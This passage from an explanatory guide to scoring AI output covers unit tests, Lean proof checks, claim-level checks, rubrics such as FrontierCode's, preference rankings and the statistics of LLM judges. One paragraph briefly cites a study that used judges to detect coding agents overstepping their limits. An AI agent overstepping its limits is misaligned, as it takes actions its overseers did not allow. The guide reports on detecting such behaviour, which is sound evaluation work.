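Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this happens with real model output. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, by hand. Each problem describes a function in words and has an average of 7.7 unit tests. A unit test runs the function on a fixed input and compares the output with the right one, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all. OpenAI's model Codex wrote many programs for each problem, and the team scored these by BLEU against the reference solutions. Failing programs often scored higher than working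 ones, so no BLEU threshold could have separated them. The team concluded that a higher BLEU score might not mean more working programs.

Tests can also find correct answers that a model does not rank first. A version of Codex with extra training wrote 100 programs per problem. At least one passed the tests on 77.5% of problems, but the program the model gave the highest average probability passed on only 44.5%. The main practical drawback is that a generated program may delete files or contact other machines, so evaluators run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to anything valuable.

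Database queries can also be scored by running them. Suppose someone asks for all bridges that closed after 2020. One query selects closing years greater than 2020 and another selects closing years of at least 2021. The queries are worded differently but return the same rows, so an evaluator who runs them will accept either. A query for closing years of 2020 or later is wrong, but it also returns the right rows if no bridge in the test database closed in 2020. Adding a bridge that closed in 2020 exposes the error.

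Every set of tests has gaps like this, because it covers only the inputs someone thought of. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting from zero. Its description gives three examples, none with more than five numbers. A program that reads only the first five numbers gets all three right but returns 3 instead of 4 for the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1.

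Tests can also fail correct programs. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe tests that require an exact error message or function name, and tests of behaviour that neither the instructions nor the existing code mention. A test for an exact error message is a small reference answer, graded by exact match. FrontierCode is a benchmark of changes to open-source projects from Cognition, which makes a coding agent. Where a task has many valid solutions, a language model edits the tests, or the code around them, to fit the names and messages in the agent's solution before the tests run. This should prevent many false rejects, though a bad edit could let a wrong solution through.

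FrontierCode also checks tests that the agent writes. It runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes there doesn't detect the bug.

### Checking a proof

Unit tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, but a computer can completely check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. In Lean, the most widely discussed of these languages in 2026, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however the author phrased or ordered the argument.

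On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. A version of about 76,000 lines followed on November 25. Computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, which *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes, confirmed both. The long version is more than 220 times the length of the short one. Even if every line of the short version also occurred in the long one, an F1 counted over lines could not exceed

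$$\frac{2\times 76{,}000}{17{,}000{,}000+76{,}000}\approx 0.009$$

so an overlap score would treat two valid proofs of the same theorem as almost completely different.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what had to be true before anyone could trust the long version:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement that experts had vetted.
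2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Programs can do the last three. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Programs can also list the axioms that a proof relies on, which matters because Lean code can compile even if its author has assumed the hard part. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms.

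A person has to decide whether the formal statement is the right one, because definitions in a formal language can differ from textbook definitions. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a book may mean something easier to prove than its author intended. The checker would accept the proof even though the statement was wrong.

A valid proof can still be a poor explanation. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the checks don't explain the proof, and reports Alpöge's statement that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still left thirteen steps without a full written proof. If the task were "Explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true", both Lean versions would pass every computer check, but most readers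 wouldn't learn from them why it is true.

### Checking claims one at a time

An evaluator can score an explanation in ordinary language by splitting it into single claims and checking each one against a source, such as a report or an encyclopedia. A language model usually does both steps. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the source supports. Coverage, which takes the place of recall, is the share of the points the answer should make that it does make.

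Suppose the answer to "Why did the city close the bridge?" is "Inspectors found cracks in the piers in March. The city closed the bridge the next day, because repairs would have cost more than a new bridge. The mayor had hidden an earlier report." An evaluator has the inspection report and the council's minutes.

| Claim | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks in the piers | supported |
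| They found them in March | supported |
| The city closed the bridge the next day | false, it was a week later |
| Repairs would have cost more than a new bridge | supported |
| The mayor had hidden an earlier report | no mention |

Precision is 3/5, or 0.60. If the evaluator's list of important points has four entries (the cracks, a failed load test, the cost of repairs and the risk to heavy lorries), the answer covers two, so coverage is 0.50. The table shows which sentences to fix, which a single verdict of "incorrect" would not. It also distinguishes the false date from the claim about the mayor, which may be true but can't be checked against the documents.

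The numbers depend on how the program splits the text. If it treats "inspectors found cracks in the piers in March" as one claim, precision falls to 2/4, although the answer hasn't changed. Padding is a bigger problem, because adding five true but trivial claims, such as "the bridge crosses a river", raises precision from 0.60 to 0.80. Coverage stays the same, so evaluators should report both numbers or count only claims that bear on the question.

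Splitting can also lose the most important part of an explanation, the causal link. The answer above says that the city closed the bridge *because* of the cost. The cost estimate and the closure can both be correct even if the cracks were the real reason. Scoring will miss this error unless the splitter lists the causal link as a separate claim.

Scoring coverage still requires something like a reference, because somebody has to decide which points matter. But a list of points is looser than a reference answer because it specifies content, not wording, and an entry can allow alternatives, such as "gives at least one documented reason for the closure".

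The *ListQA* experiment suggests that checking items one by one can work well, but each of its items was a short name with a known counterpart. Claims in an explanation are harder to isolate, and a source used to check them is rarely complete. A source may also help less when the judge already knows many of the facts, as with the Wikipedia notes that Feng and colleagues gave to ordinary judges.

### Scoring with a rubric

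Good medical advice has to do several things at once, and a list of true claims may do none of them. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one question, each with a weight and each marked as met or not met. Criteria can have negative weights, which take points away for harmful content. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the most it could earn:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{met}} w_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

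Suppose someone asks what to do for a father who has had chest pain for an hour, and the rubric has three criteria:

- +5: tells the user to call emergency services at once
- +3: explains what to do while waiting, such as having him sit down and rest
- −4: suggests giving him another person's prescription medicine

The answer "Call an ambulance now, and give him one of your own heart tablets" meets the criteria worth +5 and −4, so it earns 1 of 8 points, or 0.13. "Call an ambulance now" alone earns 5, and adding the advice to rest earns all 8. Two answers with very different wording can both get full marks.

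HealthBench, published in 2025, applies this idea to 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries created HealthBench's rubrics. The survey reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information. A model with a good average score can therefore still occasionally give dangerous answers.

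The rubric's author also chooses the weights. If the penalty for the tablets were 1 point instead of 4, the dangerous answer would earn 4 of 8. In a weighted sum, good advice can always make up for bad advice, and the weights determine how much good advice that takes.

FrontierCode avoids this trade-off by dividing its criteria into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is a criterion that a change must meet for the project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the code, to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Programs check whatever they can, including whether the change works, breaks anything else, and touches only the necessary files. A language model judges qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

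Blockers make grading mistakes more harmful because one wrong failure gives a good solution a score of 0. Suppose each blocker wrongly fails good work 2% of the time, independently. With ten blockers, 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18%, of good solutions score 0. With fourteen, 25% do. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of FrontierCode, but the effect of adding blockers matters because Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blocking criteria than its predecessor.

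Lu and colleagues report errors only for the benchmark as a whole, not for the criteria that a language model marks, so it is unknown how often the model marks those criteria as an expert would. The overall figure is also unclear, because their announcement gives it once as an 81% lower rate of false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding benchmark, and once as 81% fewer misclassifications of any kind than other leading benchmarks. The closest evidence is the German-law study *BenGER*, where a model's marks followed human marks less closely on solutions that language models had written.

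### When a rubric becomes a hidden reference

Someone writing a rubric usually has a good answer in mind, and the criteria can end up describing that answer instead of the qualities that make it good. For the bridge question, an answer that explains the cost of repairs earns no credit under the criterion "names the cracks in the piers", even if both reasons are documented. A judge that applies this criterion faithfully will mark down a correct answer because it differs from the expected one, as happens when answers are scored against a single reference.

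One FrontierCode task shows how hard it is to separate acceptable differences from errors. The agent has to write a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream with the prefix "warning:", and then use it for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer's solution sends all the lines through one call to the function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. Both versions print the same text, but Claude's fails a blocker and scores 0.

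Lu and colleagues defend the criterion. Claude's code assumes that warnings and the error stream go to the same place, so if somebody later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of each message will move. An experienced reviewer might well object to this weakness. But the task description never mentions redirecting warnings, and the criterion requires a particular way of writing the call. A criterion about the result ("if warnings are redirected, the whole message moves") would catch the same weakness and allow solutions the maintainer hadn't thought of.

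Cognition has since given unstated requirements more weight. FrontierCode 2.0 includes "thoroughness" criteria for things an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both. Colleagues expect this of each other, and a test that spells out every requirement wouldn't measure it. But the fewer requirements are spelled out in a task, the more its grade depends on whether the rubric's author and the agent make the same guess.

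FrontierCode looks for rigid criteria by having each task's designer try to break them. The designer writes a deliberately wrong or lazy solution and tries to get it accepted, then writes a valid solution unlike the official one and checks that it isn't rejected. The designer also writes four solutions of varying quality to check that the rubric gives them different scores between 0 and 100%. This process is slow. More than 20 developers spent over 40 hours on each task, so the 150 tasks in the first version took at least 6,000 hours.

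Even official solutions need checking. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. During one audit, an AI agent found a security flaw in a project's accepted code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

### Ranking systems by preference

For a wedding speech or a choice between two designs, people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down why. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same request, ideally without knowing which system wrote which, and picks one. A program then turns many such choices into a ranking. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each system a strength *s* and assumes that

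$$P(A\ \text{beats}\ B)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

Suppose system A beats system B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 75 of 100. If C's strength is set to 1, B's is 3, because 3/(3 + 1) is 0.75, and A's is 4.5, because 4.5/(4.5 + 3) is 0.60. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 4.5/(4.5 + 1), or 82%, of comparisons, although no rater has compared them. With many systems, the program computes the strengths that make the observed results most probable. A new system can be ranked without being compared with every other system.

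Giving each system a single strength is a strong assumption. If A wins on jokes and C wins on mathematics, their ranking depends on how many jokes and how much mathematics the raters happened to request. Small samples also make the results noisy. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 50% to 70%. The method also only ranks systems relative to each other, so a bad system can come first if the others are worse.

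People may also prefer an answer that is wrong. In the chatbot comparisons that Chang and colleagues used to test BLEU, users preferred the longer response about two times in three. This doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may often be more useful, but a developer could raise a system's rank by making it wordier. Raters also can't penalise an error they don't notice. Preferences are therefore best for judging taste and usefulness, and a poor way to check whether a dose or a date is right.

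### Asking whether an expert would accept the work

A ranking doesn't show whether anyone would use the best answer, so some benchmarks assess whether the work is good enough for the person who needs it. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which models with high scores on older coding benchmarks often produced changes that maintainers wouldn't have accepted, because maintainers wanted more than code that passed the tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that instead assesses whether a change is good enough to merge into the project.

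However, the maintainers wrote down their standards in advance and do not read each model's solution. The tests and rubric apply those standards, so a score estimates the decision the maintainers would make. Its accuracy depends on how completely they wrote the standards down.

The change from version 1.1 to version 2.0 shows how far results depend on the tasks and standards.

| Model | Version 1.1 (%) | Version 2.0 (%) | Drop (points) |
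|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these five grew from 10 points to 28, and among the eight models Cognition compared, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The new tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, and they are also graded more strictly, so the table doesn't show how much each change affected the scores. Anthropic reported a new best score of 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

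Paid work can be scored without a rubric. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. The professional's work sets the standard for quality but not the content, so a completely different design can pass. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Thirteen months later, according to the same Anthropic announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached about 21% each.

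This measure is close to what a client cares about, but it shows little about why work fails, because a project with one missing file gets the same verdict as a project that makes no sense. People also have to inspect finished work in many trades, which is far slower than running a test.

### When experts disagree

Preference and acceptance both rely on experts mostly agreeing, which they may not do on open-ended questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied this with AI safety research proposals, where nobody can yet look up which project would turn out to be more valuable.

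Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also stated their confidence in each judgement.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two who had scored the same proposals but hadn't taken part in the discussion. Before discussion, they agreed on 53% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels. Counting only judgements that the researcher had called strongly confident, agreement after discussion was 68%.

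The benchmark therefore keeps only the clearest cases, the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance, and the other models weren't distinguishable from it.

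Two weaknesses explain some of the models' failures. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but they tested this on only 18 pairs.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers and the models both had too little to work with. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and the models reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. The results give this some support, since Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at its highest reasoning setting. None of the other models improved with more reasoning in both of the formats the study tried.

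In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A team that wants to replace its experts with a model on questions like these would have no good evidence that the model shares their judgement, and where the experts agree only half the time, there is no stable judgement to copy.

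## How can a metric be tested before it is used on a new task?

A metric's accuracy on one task doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. In the PEDANTS experiments, token-level F1 agreed with people on 96% of answers about cause and effect but on only 59% of GPT-3.5's answers to Google questions. Anyone who wants to use a metric on a new task should first test it on questions and answers from that task, starting with the checks that take the least work.

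### Four answers to each question

The first check repeats the bridge example for a few dozen questions from the new task:

1. Choose about 40 questions that have reference answers.
2. Write four candidates for each: a faithful rewording that shares as few words as possible with the reference, the reference with its words scrambled, the reference with the smallest edit that reverses its meaning, and an answer to some other question.
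3. Ask a second person, who doesn't know which candidate is which, to mark the acceptable ones. Rewrite the candidates if that person marks anything but the rewording.
4. Score all four. The metric passes a question only if the rewording gets the highest score.

The margin is the rewording's score minus the highest score among the three bad answers, and it must be positive for a metric to pass. For the bridge question, the margin is −0.35 for character-level F1, −0.71 for token-level F1, −0.58 for chrF and −0.50 for ROUGE-L, so all four fail.

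An LLM judge returns a label instead of a score, so it passes the test if it accepts the rewording and rejects the other three. If it is instructed to ignore grammar, the scrambled answers should change the meaning, as "Brazil beat Germany" does. A long, fluent answer with one wrong detail is a useful fifth candidate, because length and detail sway some judges.

Even 40 passes out of 40 don't rule out a failure rate of 7%, since a metric with that failure rate would pass all 40 about one time in twenty. Failures on reversals are the most serious. Failures on scrambled answers matter less, because fluent systems rarely scramble their answers unless someone trains them on the metric.

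### What published test suites found

DEMETR, a machine translation dataset from Karpinska and colleagues, applies a similar test to 31,000 examples, covering 35 kinds of change to translations from ten languages. The table shows how often some of the 14 metrics they tested scored the original translation above the altered one. PRISM is a neural model trained to translate, and COMET-QE uses only the source text and the translation.

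| Metric | All changes (%) | Critical errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 66.6 | 76.9 |
| BLEU | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| COMET-QE | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| chrF | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| COMET | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| BERTScore | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| PRISM | 98.9 | 98.7 |

BERTScore's 98% on DEMETR doesn't mean that it would pass the four-answer test, which is harder. In DEMETR, the good and damaged translations differ only by the error, so a metric just has to score the damaged one slightly lower. The four-answer test compares a distant rewording with a near copy, and BERT-based metrics did badly on that kind of comparison in Kaster and colleagues' experiments.

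The size of the drop also matters. Karpinska and colleagues divided the score drop from each error by the drop from replacing the translation with an empty one. For BERTScore, this ratio was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for putting the sentence in lower case, so the harmless change lowered the score more than seven times as much.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) covers 68 kinds of accuracy error, from changed characters to mistakes that take world knowledge to notice. Each test pairs a good translation with an incorrect one. WMT has included this kind of test since 2021, and *ACES* (2023) describes a second round with the same suite. Amrhein and colleagues recommend that developers rely less on surface overlap with the reference and combine metrics that have different strengths. Kaster and colleagues found that combining the most dissimilar metrics improved results by 8% to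 13% on average. Combining metrics doesn't fix a weakness they all share, so the combination also needs to be checked with the four-answer test.

### A floor and a ceiling

A score of 0.80 means little unless the evaluator knows what a useless answer and a good human answer would score. The evaluator can estimate the useless answer's score by comparing each answer with the reference for the next question on the list. Character-level F1 gave unrelated English news sentences 0.77 to 0.80, so a system that scores 0.80 on similar sentences may be no better than one that gives unrelated answers. The same check can show that a metric is broken. COMET-QE scored the right translation above an unrelated one only about half the time, no better than guessing.

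To find the ceiling, ask a second person to answer the same questions without seeing the references, and score those answers against the first person's. On KorQuAD, for example, BERT's F1 was ten points short of perfect but within 1.5 points of the second group of people. A system's position between the two limits is

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

A score of 0.81 is halfway between a floor of 0.78 and a ceiling of 0.84. If the ceiling isn't clearly above the floor, the metric is unusable for the task. That could easily happen with explanations, since "crossing it was dangerous" scores below the sentence about bread.

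A low ceiling has two possible causes, and reading the second person's answers will usually show which one applies. If the answers give the same information as the references in other words, the metric is the problem. If they give different correct information, the task needs more references or a criterion that doesn't rely on them.

### Comparing the metric with human graders

The next check needs real answers from the systems under test. Draw about 200 at random, have two people grade each one without seeing the metric's verdict, and let a third settle disagreements. If the metric returns a number, choose the cut-off on a separate set of answers. The result is a table like this invented one:

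| | People say right | People say wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Metric accepts | 130 | 10 |
| Metric rejects | 10 | 50 |

The metric agrees with people on 180 of 200 answers, or 90%. The 95% margin of error from sampling is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{200}}\approx 0.042$$

so the true agreement is probably between 86% and 94%, and halving the margin would take 800 answers. The error rates are less certain because they rest on fewer answers. The metric falsely rejects 10 of 140 right answers (7%) and falsely accepts 10 of 60 wrong ones (17%), but with only 60 wrong answers the true false-accept rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%.

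Two graders who both accept most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the two graded independently, each accepting answers at its usual rate. In the table, both accept 70% of answers, so p<sub>e</sub> = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and kappa = 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. According to *AdversaBench* (2026), researchers usually call values above 0.8 strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate.

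Now suppose that 180 of the 200 answers are right and the metric accepts everything. Agreement is still 90%, but p<sub>e</sub> is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a lenient judge looks accurate in this case because the system it grades is usually right. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies in which judges agreed with medical experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One study it covers had 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59.

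Kappa can also be misleadingly low when the behavior being judged is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used judges to spot coding agents that overstepped their limits. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with human graders in one category and slightly below zero in two others. Violations in those two were so rare that a few disagreements made kappa this low despite high raw agreement.

*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa. Both depend less on how common each label is, but they can overrate a metric when one label is very common, while kappa can underrate it. The metric that accepts everything would get 0.80 on PABAK and 0.89 on AC1.

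Reporting false accepts and false rejects separately is safer. If a single number is necessary, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. This average, called balanced accuracy, is 88% for the metric in the table and 50%, the same as a coin toss, for the one that accepts everything. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for ordinary accuracy.

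Repeatability can't replace this comparison. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always prefers the first of two answers would return the same verdicts every time.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge with known error rates distorts accuracy in a predictable way. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, and two systems are truly right 60% and 80% of the time. The judge will report

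$$0.60\times0.95+0.40\times0.10=0.61,\qquad 0.80\times0.95+0.20\times0.10=0.78$$

The weaker system's score rises by one point, the stronger one's falls by two, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17. Collot and colleagues show that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two rates minus 1, which here is 0.95 + 0.90 − 1, or 0.85. A poor judge therefore makes a small real difference between systems harder to detect.

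Running the calculation backwards recovers the true accuracy. If p is the share of answers the judge accepts, q<sub>1</sub> the share of right answers it accepts and q<sub>0</sub> the share of wrong answers it rejects, then

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the first system, this gives (0.61 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

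The two rates have to come from answers that both people and the judge have graded, and uncertainty about them carries over into the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. It also covers whether a team that has to label answers anyway should skip the judge and use the labels alone. Under the paper's formula, a judge that is equally good at spotting right and wrong answers has to grade at least 85% of each correctly before it can help.

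The judge in the example meets that threshold. If the true accuracy is 70%, 200 human labels alone give a margin of ±6.4 points. Using the same labels to correct the judge's verdicts on a very large test gives ±4.0. But when Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate in every case. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to improve on human labels alone.

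### Checking each system separately

Using one correction for all systems works only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong the results can be otherwise. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test whose correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

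| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction for both systems | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the better system lower, and the shared correction roughly doubled the error. For Mistral Large, the sum of the two rates minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting each system separately removed the confident mistake, but the resulting intervals were about 100 points wide.

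PPI++ starts with each system's accuracy as measured by human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it, giving the judge less weight the worse the judge is. Its estimate put the better system ahead, but by too large a margin.

Lee and colleagues showed that the correction still works when the share of right answers changes between the labelled set and the test, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's biology example breaks that condition, so the two results are consistent. Evaluators can check the condition by labelling some answers from every system, though small samples will reveal only large differences in error rates. With 50 wrong answers per system and a false-accept rate near 10%, the difference between two systems' rates has a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points.

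Near ties remain risky even when this check looks fine. On mathematics, the two systems were almost exactly level and the judges seemed about equally reliable on both, yet the raw verdicts put Gemma about four points behind. In doubtful cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most convenient answer.

### When a model may replace human graders

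Agreement figures don't settle whether a judge is good enough to replace people, because people also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with each human grader in turn:

1. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
2. Leave out one person. On each item, count how many of the remaining people the model agrees with, and how many the left-out person agrees with.
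3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
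5. Repeat for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose graders A and B accept an answer, C rejects it, and the model accepts it. With C left out, the model agrees with both remaining graders and C agrees with neither, so the model wins the item. With A left out, the model and A each agree with B but not with C, so they tie.

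Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, which asks which of two chatbot conversations is better. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with questions about shape.

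The allowance strongly affects the verdict. Below 0.05 nearly every model failed, and above 0.3 nearly every model passed. The allowance is also largest for experts, so a model can pass while noticeably worse than the experts it replaces. Calderon and colleagues defend this on cost grounds and ask researchers to justify the value they choose. A team grading medical advice could reasonably set the allowance near zero.

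*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people grade every item. The test draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement in the group rises by more than about 10%. The study applied it to 18 models on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough to run the test.

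One dataset, a set of images, also has official labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate ones did.

### When the human graders disagree

Human grades can be wrong, and sometimes people hardly agree on them, as with the safety proposals in *TASTE*. Omar and colleagues advise measuring agreement between the human graders first and running their test only if that agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that. Low agreement often means the instructions were vague, and a team can rewrite them before paying for more labels.

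A team could also choose careless graders to make its model look good. Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure can't fully prevent this, and they ask researchers to publish the human labels, the graders' expertise and how well the graders agreed.

Some disagreement between graders is legitimate. If two groups judge offensive language differently, a model that matches the larger group's judgments can pass the test even if it ignores the smaller group's. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three graders per item from each group.

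Comparison with human grades won't reveal a bias that people and the model share, such as a preference for longer answers. The four-answer test can help because the people who write its answers know which one is right. Teams should also repeat the checks when a system starts to write differently or a supplier replaces the judge, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

### Which criterion for which task

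The table gives a starting point for choosing a criterion, along with the problem to look for first.

| Task | Suitable criterion | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers, codes, exact quotations | Exact match | Clean-up doesn't change the content |
| Speech transcripts | Word error rate | Numbers and spellings have one form |
| Short phrases copied from a passage | Token- or character-level F1 with several references | Systems' answers have similar lengths |
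| Short facts in free wording | LLM judge with a reference | References are correct and current |
| Lists of names | A verdict on each item, then precision and recall | Aliases count as matches |
| Ranking translation systems | LLM judge, with chrF as a cheap second score | The judge's errors are similar for each system |
| Explanations and advice | Rubric or claim checks | Criteria allow correct answers nobody planned for |
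| Programs, database queries, formal proofs | Tests or a proof checker | Tests cover unusual inputs, and the formal statement is the intended one |
| Speeches, designs, professional work | Human preference or expert acceptance | Raters agree more often than chance |
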